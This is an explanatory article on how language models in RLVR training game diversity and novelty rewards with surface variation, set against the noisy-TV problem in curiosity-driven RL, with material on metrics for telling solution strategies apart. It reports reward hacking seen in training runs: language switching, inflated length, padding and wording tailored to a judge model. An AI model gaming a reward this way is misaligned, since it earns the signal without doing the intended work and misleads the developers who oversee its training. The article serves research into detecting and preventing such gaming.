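# How language models game diversity and novelty rewards with superficial variation

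## What diversity rewards are and how they can be gamed

A diversity reward is a bonus that some training methods give a language model when its solutions to a problem differ from one another. Developers add it because reinforcement learning, a standard way of improving a model's mathematics and programming, tends to leave the model with fewer ways of solving a problem. A program computes the bonus from the text of the solutions, so a model can get it by rewording one solution instead of finding a different one.

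### Training on checked answers

A language model writes by drawing one token at a time (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, so the same prompt usually produces a different text on each run. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses this randomness to get several responses to each training problem. An automatic check compares each final answer with the known one, and an update to the model's weights makes the responses that passed more likely. Each complete response is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave the method its name, used a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. The reward depends only on the final answer, so two correct rollouts get the same reward even if they solve the problem differently.

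Most of the diversity rewards discussed below sit on top of one training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier algorithms trained a second model to estimate how much reward to expect on a given problem. GRPO drops that model and uses the group's average reward as the yardstick. Each rollout gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

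Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes every token of a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the problem is to add up the first 100 odd numbers, and four of eight rollouts reach the correct answer, 10,000. The rewards are four ones and four zeros, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets −1. If all eight are correct, or none are, every advantage is zero and the model learns essentially nothing from the group, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out.

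### Why the range of solutions shrinks

Suppose also that three of the four correct rollouts use the formula for an arithmetic series and the fourth uses a geometric picture. All four get +1, but training reinforces the formula three times and the picture only once, so even more of the next group will probably use the formula.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analyzes this in general. The RLVR objective is the total probability of a correct answer, however that probability is divided among the correct solutions, so a model that always writes the same one scores as well as a model that spreads evenly over all of them. Sampling favors solutions that are already common, because the expected reinforcement of a correct solution is proportional to its current probability. The ratio between a common solution and a rare one therefore tends to grow with each update.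 Once a solution is rare enough, it stops appearing at all. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples. When it is absent, nothing reinforces it, and it loses share as the others gain. In a toy environment with three correct outputs, where the researchers could track every probability exactly, nearly all the probability moved to the output that was most likely at the start. When the outputs started out equally likely, chance determined which one became dominant.

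Their analysis leaves out a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) include the penalty and still find narrowing. In their model, a correct solution that was more likely at the start is more likely to be reinforced, and its probability rises in proportion to the probability it already had.

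The loss of diversity also spreads to problems where the model has never earned a reward. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted the distinct final answers that two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters gave over the course of training, and compared them with the same number of samples from the untrained versions. On problems still unsolved, the models in training tried fewer different answers. Since no rollout on those problems had been correct, no reward there could have caused the drop, and they conclude that it carried over from problems the model had solved. This matters because unsolved problems are where trying something else would help most.

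### What pass@k measures

The usual evidence of narrowing comes from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, pass@1 is 5% and pass@64 is about 96%. To estimate pass@k for a whole benchmark, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n samples per problem and count the c correct ones. They then average 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. Their code model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each, and 70.2% with 100 samples each. They also found that more random sampling works better when k is large, because the samples vary more and only one has to be correct.

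RLVR typically raises pass@1 and can lower pass@k at large k. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% over the last three quarters of training, from the 5th pass over the data to the 20th, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Researchers disagree about what such a fall implies. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the reasoning paths of RLVR models were already present in the models they started from, and that the trained models could solve a narrower range of problems. The 2026 overtraining study also found a fall but interpreted it differently, because some problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although a larger number stopped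 being solvable. The fall is not inevitable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by adding guidance from a teacher model on problems near the limit of the model's ability.

Pass@k is only indirect evidence of the variety of methods a model can use, though. It counts solved problems, so a model that can solve each problem in only one way can still score very well.

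### Paying for difference

Developers have practical reasons to want the variety back. People often run a model many times on a hard problem and keep the best result, which works poorly if every attempt goes wrong in the same way. Variety may also help during training, since a second approach sometimes produces the first correct rollout on a problem where the usual approach fails. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this by training one model on the more varied rollouts and another on the less varied ones. The first scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics benchmarks and 2.6 points higher on benchmarks from other fields. Outside mathematics, varied answers can be what the user wants. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) asked a model four times where to shop for a leather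 wallet, and it answered "Amazon" every time.

A typical diversity reward scores each rollout by its average distance from the others in its group, using some measure of distance between two texts. Hu and colleagues multiply this score by a weight and add it to the reward for correctness. Li and colleagues multiply the two rewards. Either way, the result replaces r_i in the advantage formula, and the rest of training stays the same.

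A novelty reward instead compares an output with what the model produced earlier in training. Song and colleagues used a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given the same final answer to the same question. An answer therefore earns 0.5 on its fourth appearance and 0.1 on its hundredth. They also tried a within-group version, which penalises answers that repeat inside the current batch.

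Diversity and novelty can each occur without the other. A model that writes the same four solutions in every group, week after week, is diverse but not novel. If a model's rollouts all switch together from one method to another, they are novel even though they don't differ from each other. Song and colleagues therefore expect comparison with the past to help the model find correct answers during training, and comparison within the batch to keep its outputs varied when someone samples it later.

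This bonus depends only on the final answer, so a model gains nothing by rewording a solution. But the bonus also doesn't reward using a different method, since every correct solution to the odd-numbers problem ends in 10,000. To reward different methods, a developer has to compare the steps in the solutions.

### Different text, same solution

The designer of a diversity reward usually wants different strategies, meaning different underlying methods of reaching the answer. The metric has only text to go on. Two texts can differ in wording, notation, layout, length or irrelevant content while the method stays the same, and all such differences count here as surface variation. (Where one strategy ends and another begins is a hard question in its own right.)

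Three correct solutions to the odd-numbers problem show how badly this can go. The texts are short and invented for the purpose.

| Solution | Text | Average distance from the other two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Series formula | The first 100 odd numbers run from 1 to 199. By the series formula, the sum is 100 × (1 + 199)/2 = 10000. | 0.68 |
| Reworded formula | Let a = 1, l = 199 and n = 100. Then S = n(a + l)/2 = 50 · 200 = 10000. | 0.83 |
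| Growing square | The first 100 odd numbers run from 1 to 199. Drawn as L-shaped strips of dots, they build a square 100 dots wide, so the sum is 100 × 100 = 10000. | 0.70 |

The reworded formula is the series formula with letters in place of words. The growing square is a different idea that doesn't use a series formula. It starts with one dot. Adding three dots along two sides makes a 2 × 2 square, adding five more makes a 3 × 3 square, and after the hundredth odd number the square measures 100 × 100.

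A simple word-overlap metric lists the distinct words and numbers in each text, ignoring symbols and capitalization. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the share of the combined list that appears in both. The series formula and the reworded formula share 5 of 26 entries, all of them numbers, so their distance is 21/26, or 0.81. The series formula and the growing square share 13 of 29, so their distance is 16/29, or 0.55. The metric therefore rates two texts that use the same method as much more different than two that use different methods.

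This happens because the growing-square solution opens with the same sentence as the series-formula solution and ends in nearly the same way, as correct solutions to one problem often do. Its new idea takes up only a dozen words in between. The reworded formula keeps the same idea but changes almost all the wording.

Using these distances as a bonus in training makes the problem worse. Suppose the three texts form a group. All are correct, so their correctness rewards are equal and cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean. Only the bonus is left, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight, so lowering that weight does not help. The advantages are +1.40 for the reworded formula, −0.53 for the growing square and −0.87 for the series formula. An update on this group therefore makes the growing square, the one real alternative, less likely.

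The reversal also occurs in solutions that models actually write. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) show three solutions to one problem. Two use the discriminant of a quadratic equation but differ in their algebra, while the third uses a different method but has notation similar to one of the first two. The standard metrics they tested scored the two discriminant solutions as more diverse than the pair with similar notation.

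### The forms that gaming takes

A model can raise a text-based diversity score without a new strategy in at least six ways:

- Paraphrase: the model changes words and sentence order and keeps every step.
- Changed notation: the line y = mx + b becomes mx − y + b = 0.
- Text after the answer: the model gives its result and then keeps writing about something else.
- Another language: a solution in Chinese shares almost no word sequences with the same solution in English.
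- Greater length: a longer rollout has room for more phrases that no other rollout contains.
- Wording that suits a particular judge: where another model decides which solutions differ, certain phrasings lead it to count one method as two.

Padding is extra text, before or after the answer, that raises measured diversity without adding anything to the solution. Several forms of gaming have appeared in real training runs. Li and colleagues found language switching, Hu and colleagues found sharp increases in output length, and Lee and colleagues found a model adapting to its judge.

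These are all cases of reward hacking, which Hu and colleagues describe as exploiting flaws or ambiguities in a reward function to score highly without really doing the intended task. The model doesn't need to intend to fool the metric, or even represent it, because training reinforces whatever scores highly. Rollouts vary by chance. If one happens to use unusual notation or ramble on after the answer, the metric gives it a higher score, and the update makes that habit a little more likely. The next group then contains more of it.

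A diversity reward is also likely to reinforce surface variation before new strategies. Hu and colleagues note that on hard problems, a reward for diversity is much easier to get than a reward for being right. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out that a diversity reward can act only on behaviour that already appears in the sampled rollouts. Nearly every group of rollouts varies in wording, but some may contain only one strategy, particularly when RLVR has already narrowed the model's outputs. In those groups, the bonus can reinforce only rewording.

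## The noisy-TV problem and how far the comparison holds

Researchers encountered a similar failure in reinforcement learning long before language models. Those who train agents in mazes and video games also give agents bonuses for novelty, because the task's reward may be hundreds of actions away and an agent that moves at random may never reach it. Some of these bonuses draw the agent to a source of random images, such as a television showing static, and keep it there. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

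### How a reward for surprise goes wrong

One common curiosity bonus uses a second network, called a world model, to predict the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The bonus is the size of the prediction error. In a corridor the agent has walked many times, the world model predicts well and the bonus is small. In an unfamiliar room the error is large, so the bonus rewards the agent for going there. As the world model learns the room, the bonus shrinks and the agent moves on.

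All of this relies on errors shrinking with experience, but *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) pointed out that some errors don't shrink. If part of the environment is random, the world model keeps making mistakes there and the agent keeps collecting reward, although nothing is left to learn. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes an agent sitting in front of a screen full of white noise.

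*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid world in which every cell shows 200 pixels, each on or off. In one half of the grid, each cell always shows the same pattern, so the world model can learn it. In the other half, every pixel is set at random on each visit, with equal odds of being on or off. The best possible prediction there is 0.5 for each pixel, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long training lasts. A reward for prediction error is therefore eventually highest in the half where the patterns can't be learned.

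### A television in a maze

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They had not seen the effect in their experiments on games, so they built an environment to produce it. The agent starts in a nine-room maze, in the room furthest from the goal. It can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earns +1 for reaching the goal and zero otherwise. With this reward alone, the agent did not find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

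They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both versions of the curiosity bonus they tested, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when the experiment ran for long enough.

The agent in this maze holds the TV's remote control, which matters for language models. Burda and colleagues warn that an agent can reward itself without making any progress if it is the source of the randomness.

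### The remedies and what they leave unsolved

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduces random network distillation (RND), which changes the prediction task. A network with random, frozen weights converts each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the bonus. The correct output is a fixed function of an observation the agent already has, so the second network doesn't have to predict the future, and randomness in the environment no longer makes the task impossible.

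In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that earned a bonus for failing to predict the next observation ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so no model could predict whether one more step would carry the agent through the doorway. This agent's average score was 400, compared with 8,152 for an agent using RND.

RND doesn't fully remove the attraction of static, though. A new frame of static still differs from the frames that the second network trained on, so the network's error can stay high until the network generalizes to static as a whole. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with RND spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noisy television as an agent trained to reach a specified goal. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent could carry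 the television around and watch it at any time, and watching it still earned the highest RND bonus.

Another remedy is to filter the observations. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained a network to infer which action the agent had taken between two consecutive observations. Leaves moving in the wind don't help with this task, so training doesn't push the network to represent them. The world model then predicts the network's features instead of raw pixels. When white noise replaced 40% of the image, the agent with filtered features still achieved a perfect score on a maze task, while a version that predicted pixels did worse. But the filter only protects against noise that the agent doesn't control. The bonus based on filtered features was one of the two that the television slowed down in the nine-room maze, where the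 agent could change the channel.

The oldest remedy, Schmidhuber's, is to reward learning progress, meaning the reduction in prediction error. Static then earns no reward, because predictions of it never improve. Schmidhuber found that in a small, partly random world with 100 states, the world model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. Progress is hard to measure in larger environments, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to do it. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train an extra network to estimate the world model's error before its latest update, and use the difference between that estimate and the current error as the reward.

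They compared these bonuses in MountainCar, a simple driving task, after adding an action that froze the car and returned random numbers. The table gives the share of possible position and speed combinations that each agent visited.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
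| Features tied to the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The filtered features did best without noise and worst with it, because the agent itself causes the noise in this setting. Learning progress was the most robust to noise, but it explored less than the filtered features when there was none.

### The language model writes its own noise

For language models, a rollout corresponds to an observation, a new strategy to a discovery worth making, and paraphrases and irrelevant detail to the static on the TV. The basic comparison holds because in both cases the metric responds to variation of any kind, and worthless variation is easier to get than useful variation.

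The noise is harder to filter out for a language model because the model writes every word of its rollouts, whereas a television exists independently of the agent, even if the agent holds the remote. The remedy of keeping only what the agent controls therefore doesn't carry over, because it would keep every paraphrase.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without experiments, makes a similar but broader objection. It argues that curiosity should concern how an environment responds to an agent's actions, whereas several "curiosity" bonuses for language models score only the model's own output. One of its examples is *CDE* (2025), which rewards perplexity, a measure that is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own response. An improbable sentence may contain a new idea or just odd phrasing. *CDE* acknowledges that the bonus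 could encourage improbable, low-quality text, and limits the bonus to a fraction of the original reward.

The distraction is also harder to detect in a language model. An agent that watches television stops moving toward the goal, so its score suffers and the developer notices. A model that rewords a correct solution still gets the answer right, so its accuracy can stay the same while it earns the whole bonus by rewording. Someone has to examine the strategies in its solutions to see that this is happening.

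A within-group diversity reward is in one respect easier to game than the curiosity bonuses that failed on the noisy TV, because it doesn't fade with familiarity. A curiosity bonus fades for anything the world model can learn, so a television that cycled through four fixed pictures would soon earn the agent nothing. A within-group reward compares only the responses in the same group. If a model writes the same four wordings of the series formula in every group, it earns as much for them in the thousandth group as in the first, so it needs only a few memorized variants and no source of noise. Rewarding learning progress would not help, because a within-group reward involves no predictor whose progress could be measured.

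RND does have a memory when applied to text, because its second network trains on past rollouts. But it is hard to predict how fast the bonus will fade. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that the rate depends on the network's training dynamics and is not well defined, unlike the rate for a count-based bonus.

### Counting texts or counting strategies

A count-based bonus, such as the 1/√n that Song and colleagues gave for final answers, shrinks at a known rate. For a developer who wants varied solutions, whether the bonus works depends on what it counts.

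Suppose a model solves the odd-numbers problem 10,000 times, always with the series formula but in new words each time, and then produces its first growing-square solution. One developer keeps a count for each exact text, and another keeps a count for each strategy.

| Rollout | Count for exact text | Bonus | Count for strategy | Bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st series formula | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
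| 4th, reworded | 1 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 100th, reworded | 1 | 1.00 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 10,000th, reworded | 1 | 1.00 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1st growing square | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

Over the 10,000 series-formula rollouts, the exact-text bonus totals 10,000 and the strategy bonus about 199. More importantly, the new method earns the same exact-text bonus as another paraphrase of the old one.

Under GRPO, the choice between counting exact texts and counting strategies changes what the model learns. Suppose a group of eight correct rollouts contains the first growing square and seven new rewordings of the series formula. With exact-text counts, all eight earn the same bonus, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. With strategy counts, the growing square gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38.

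An exact-text count usually has no effect, because long solutions almost never repeat word for word. It does harm when solutions are short enough to repeat, because a reworded copy then gets a higher reward than an exact one.

A model will not run out of paraphrases. A solution with thirty places where the model can choose freely between two wordings has over a billion versions. Researchers met the same difficulty in games. Burda and colleagues note that outside small, finite sets of states, an agent visits most states at most once, so visit counts carry little information. Pathak and colleagues add that bonuses based on counts can fail in the same way as bonuses based on prediction error.

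Counts can also be too coarse. In preliminary experiments, *CDE* converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the text, and sorted the embeddings into cells. Most responses fell in the same cell or in neighboring ones, so the counts barely distinguished them.

Counting strategies is the text version of a standard technique in games. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) uses a grid world with butterflies that drift at random. Its counts depend on variables such as the agent's position and action, but not on the butterflies' positions. The designer of a grid world knows which variables are noise, but with written solutions, someone must first decide which texts share a strategy, and mistakes in that decision bring noise back into the counts. If a classifier treated the series formula in words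 and in letters as two strategies, the model would earn a reward for each.

### What researchers have measured in language models

The comparison still rests mostly on argument. Several papers on language models guard against something like the noisy TV, but this is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. *XRPO* (2025) lists avoiding rewards for "spurious randomness" among the challenges of rewarding novelty. *Count Counts* (2025) removes its count-based bonus from content unrelated to the problem, such as Python code in a mathematics task where the model has no tool to run it.

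Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) come closest to a direct measurement in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*. They added an RND bonus to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and trained three models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics. They computed the bonus from the model's hidden states (the numbers the network computes while it processes a text), averaged over the response, rather than from the words themselves. When every rollout could earn the bonus, training became unstable, because a model could raise its reward with what they call "novel garbage". They therefore gave the bonus only to correct rollouts.

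Even then, the bonus made the wording more varied and the choice of tokens less predictable, but accuracy in mathematics was slightly lower than with the same training without the bonus. The models also scored modestly below their starting point on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following.

The noisy-TV comparison predicts more measured novelty without better problem solving. Punjwani and Goldblum mention that a model may learn to rephrase the same strategy, but their accuracy results can't establish that this happened, because the models might have tried different methods that worked less well. Distinguishing the two would require sorting the rollouts by strategy and checking which ones earned the bonus.

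A second negative result comes from *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), where RND did worse than plain GRPO on programming tasks. This result is harder to interpret than the first because only failed attempts received the bonus, so the worse performance may have come from rewarding failure as much as from rewarding noise.

There is also evidence that an RND bonus rewards some useful variation in text. Punjwani and Goldblum used the bonus to train separate "explorer" copies of the model. From the explorers' correct solutions that finished within a length limit and contained no repetition loops, they kept the shortest for each problem. They trained a fresh copy of the model on these solutions, then continued with RLVR without the bonus. With the same amount of reinforcement learning, this beat DAPO on accuracy and pass@k. Over several rounds, the final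 model came close to the explorers on a measure of semantic diversity, while the variety of its wording declined. The explorers' novelty therefore seems to have been a mixture of rewording and useful variation, some of which a filter could recover, whereas television static contains nothing useful.

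## Deciding what counts as a different solution

Anyone who builds a diversity reward has to decide what should vary before choosing a metric. Every metric has a definition of difference built into it, so it is safer to write your own definition first, have people label some pairs of solutions as same or different, and then check whether the metric matches their labels.

### A definition people can apply

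Lee and colleagues did this for mathematics problems with a known answer. They compare only correct solutions. Two solutions use different approaches (strategies, in the terms used here) if they diverge meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- Mathematical tools: one solution uses algebra and the other geometry.
- Structural set-up: one defines a helper function and the other substitutes directly.
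- Viewpoint: one places a figure on coordinates and the other reasons about the figure itself.

By this definition, the growing square is a different strategy from the series formula because it treats the sum as an area. The definition depends largely on how "meaningfully" is interpreted, since almost any two solutions differ a little in how they set up the problem.

To test whether people could apply the definition, the researchers formed four pairs of model-written solutions for each of 20 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. They recruited 17 graduate students with degrees in engineering-related fields as annotators. Each pair went to two annotators, who judged it independently. The two agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs (80%), and the researchers settled the other 16.

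That 80% is only about 30 points above what two people would reach by guessing at random, since by the researchers' own labels half the pairs used the same strategy and half didn't. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The definition therefore works well for some kinds of mathematics and poorly for others, and a metric can't be validated more precisely than the labels it is tested against.

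### Why metrics miss the method

The researchers compared these labels with two common metrics. One measures how many two-word sequences two solutions don't share, and the other measures the distance between their embeddings. Both metrics gave large distances for some pairs that used the same strategy and small distances for some pairs that used different strategies. Lee and colleagues trace these errors to two confounds.

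The first is shared set-up text: restated conditions, standard opening steps and the line that gives the answer. It was measured as the share of a problem's correct solutions that contain each word, averaged over all the words in the solutions. If a problem has eight correct solutions, a word that appears in two of them counts as 25%. The median problem scored 61.2%, which overstates the amount of set-up text because it includes ordinary words such as "the" and "is". Even so, both metrics were substantially worse at separating same-strategy pairs from different-strategy pairs on problems that scored above the median.

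The second confound is paraphrase. The researchers produced three light and three heavier rewrites of each solution. The light rewrites changed only local wording and notation. The heavier ones also changed the presentation, for instance from a wordy explanation to a compact one. Light rewriting alone pushed same-strategy pairs further apart than pairs that used different strategies, and heavier rewriting added little.

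This comparison is somewhat lopsided because the different-strategy pairs kept their original wording and both solutions in each pair came from the same model. But a diversity reward is used in similar conditions, since all the rollouts in a group come from one model.

### Detecting a third strategy

A metric can be unreliable on single pairs and still rank whole groups correctly, so the researchers also tested group rankings. This required problems that several strategies can solve. GPT-5.2 proposed four strategies per problem, and Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, tried to carry out each one. The researchers kept a problem if at least three distinct strategies led to a correct answer.

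The share of problems that passed rose with difficulty, from 0.7% (9 of 1,319) in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to 32.9% in MATH and 48.6% in the harder OlympiadBench. This matters for choosing training data, because on a set like GSM8K a diversity reward can reward almost nothing except surface variation.

The ranking test used 469 MATH problems. A language-model judge sorted correct solutions by strategy, and the researchers then drew two sets of four solutions so that one set covered one more strategy than the other. They recorded how often each metric gave the more varied set the higher score, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

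In tests, five metrics based on word sequences, embeddings, distinct equations and reasoning steps all did well at distinguishing one strategy from two. They did substantially worse at distinguishing two from three and three from four. The same thing happened with other embedding models and on OlympiadBench problems.

Lee and colleagues explain the first result this way: solutions that share a strategy look nearly identical, so even a crude metric can tell them from a mixed set. Once both sets contain several strategies, both look varied. For metrics that average the distances between pairs, counting also explains part of the drop, because four solutions form six pairs and the researchers spread the solutions as evenly as possible over the strategies.

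| Comparison | Less varied set | More varied set | Pairs with different strategies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One strategy against two | 4 | 2 + 2 | 0 of 6 against 4 of 6 |
| Two against three | 2 + 2 | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 of 6 against 5 of 6 |
| Three against four | 2 + 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 of 6 against 6 of 6 |

Going from one strategy to two changes four pairs, while adding a third or a fourth changes only one pair each. Each of these later additions therefore shifts the average only a quarter as much, and differences in wording can easily hide the shift.

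Averaging is only part of the problem, because a metric that gave 0 to every same-strategy pair and 1 to every other pair would pass all three comparisons even with averaging. When the researchers tested the pairwise metrics on single pairs, with no averaging, the metrics did only about as well as they had in the comparison of one strategy against two. One of them, which has a language model break each solution into steps before comparing them, did no better than counting two-word sequences.

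Developers could still use metrics like these to detect that a model has collapsed to one strategy, but not to tell reliably whether a model that already uses two has found a third.

### What extra strategies are worth

This effort is worthwhile only if varied strategies are useful. To test this, Lee and colleagues gave three models written plans for solving each problem, collected many solutions per plan, and assembled sets of equal size that covered one, two or four plans. Solutions were equally likely to be correct, on average, in every set, so any difference in results between sets had to come from the mix of plans.

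They then combined the solutions in three ways: by majority vote on the final answer, by letting a scoring model pick the best solution, and by pass@k. Sets with more strategies did better under all three. These are the results for majority voting:

| Model | 16 solutions, one strategy | 16 solutions, four strategies | 4 solutions, four strategies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 64.9% | 56.6% |
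| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 57.4% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 71.6% | 66.0% |

For two of the three models, four attempts with four strategies did about as well as sixteen attempts with one. This is probably because attempts with the same strategy tend to make the same mistakes, so a wrong answer can win the vote. Pass@16 was also 4.5 to 7.7 points higher with four strategies than with one.

These gains are probably close to the best case, since GPT-5.2 wrote the plans and the researchers removed those that never worked. When GPT-4o-mini generated its own strategies, its gain from majority voting over 16 solutions was 2.4 points instead of 6.4.

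The model also has to be able to carry out the strategy. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions in each response. One copy learned from examples with three different strategies, and the other from examples that presented one strategy in three formats. On problems where the model could carry out the alternative strategies, the first copy was 11.69 percentage points more accurate. On the 30 problems where only a stronger model could carry them out, the advantage was 3.50 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. With so few problems, a modest benefit remains possible.

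For a developer, the useful target is therefore the range of strategies the model can carry out, which is narrower than what a textbook would list. These experiments also don't show that rewarding variety during training will produce it. When Lee and colleagues put a judge of strategies into the training reward, the model adapted to the judge instead of becoming more varied.

### When a program can check for sameness

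For some outputs, a program can decide exactly whether two answers are the same. Graphs (sets of points joined by edges) are a simple case. Suppose a prompt asks for a graph that connects five points with four edges. One rollout gives the edges {12, 23, 34, 45} and another {13, 35, 25, 24}, where 12 is the edge between points 1 and 2.

A worked example in a Stanford student project includes two graphs, 1–2–3–4–5 and 1–3–5–2–4, and describes the second as structurally unique. The graphs share no edge, so a metric that compares edge lists gives them the largest possible distance. The second graph's edge list is unique in that example, but its structure is the same as the first's, since each graph is a single path through all five points. Renaming 2 as 3, 3 as 5, 4 as 2 and 5 as 4 turns the first into the second.

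Two other graphs make the problem clearer. The distance here is 1 minus the ratio of shared edges to edges in the combined list.

| Graph | Edges | Distance from the first path | Same structure as the first path? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relabeled path | 13, 35, 25, 24 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Star | 12, 13, 14, 15 | 0.86 | No |
| Fork | 12, 23, 34, 35 | 0.40 | No |

The relabeled path gets the highest score although it is the only one of the three with nothing new. The path, the star and the fork are the only possible structures for this prompt, but there are 125 different edge lists, 60 of which are paths. If the reward is based on edge lists, a model could keep earning reward by relabeling one path. A program can compare structures instead by trying all 120 ways of relabeling five points and checking whether any makes the two lists match.

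Ignoring labels is right only if they are arbitrary. If the points were named cities and the edges railway lines, the two paths would be different networks, and a planner might want to see both. Someone still has to decide which differences count, even though the computation is exact.

Programs can similarly be compared by running them. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) took 108 competition problems and removed the goal, leaving only a description of the input, an example and an empty function to fill in, so the model could write any function. They call a program valid if it returns something on every test input without an error. Two valid programs are equivalent if their outputs match on all the test inputs. The model writes 32 programs per prompt, and the score is the number of distinct behaviors among the valid programs,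 divided by 32.

Renaming variables or rearranging code does not raise this score. The tests may miss an unusual input on which two programs differ, but this only makes the measured diversity too low. The choice of score also changed which models looked more diverse. Models that had also gone through reinforcement learning wrote programs with less varied wording and syntax than models fine-tuned only on example responses, but scored higher on distinct behaviors. Much of the higher score came from writing more programs that ran. Among valid programs alone, the models trained with reinforcement learning produced more duplicates.

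Shypula and colleagues used the score to evaluate models, and it would need changes to serve as a reward. A function that always returns 1 and one that always returns 2 are both valid and behave differently on every input, so a model could get the full score with 32 such functions. Comparing behavior removes the reward for rewording, but a model can still earn reward for differences that nobody wants.

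The test also depends on the task being open-ended. If the prompt asks for a program that sorts a list, every correct program returns the same sorted list, so they all count as one solution. To tell the algorithms apart, a metric has to compare what the programs do as they run. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) discusses a method by Zhang and Lu that compares the intermediate states of two programs. On a scale where 1 means identical, the method's average score was 1.00 for six pairs that implement one algorithm in two ways, such as a search written with recursion or with a loop, and 0.46 for 17 pairs of different algorithms, such as quick sort and bubble sort. An embedding model for code gave 0.97 and 0.89, so it barely separated the two kinds of pair. But Zhang and Lu's method only works when the programs have intermediate states that can be lined up, which isn't the case for many competition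 problems.

### How fine the categories should be

A fourth solution to the odd-numbers problem pairs 1 with 199, 3 with 197 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 200. Textbooks often use this pairing to prove the series formula. Whether it counts as a separate strategy depends on how finely one divides strategies, which none of the definitions above specifies.

The definition of a different solution can greatly change a measurement of diversity. Jangra and Muresan collected pairs of human-written programs for 7,623 competition problems, using similarity metrics and language-model judges to pick pairs with different algorithms. They then labeled every program at three levels: its overall paradigm (such as simulation), its specific techniques and its data structures.

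| What counts as a difference | Pairs that differ | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paradigm only | 3,276 | 43% |
| Paradigm or technique | 5,276 | 69% |
| Paradigm, technique or data structure | 6,948 | 91% |

The remaining 675 pairs have the same labels at all three levels, although the judges had accepted them as different. A designer who wants varied programs could justify choosing any of these rows. Jangra and Muresan's instructions to their judges suggest one way to choose, at least for data structures. Under these instructions, a new data structure makes a solution distinct if it changes how the running time grows with input size.

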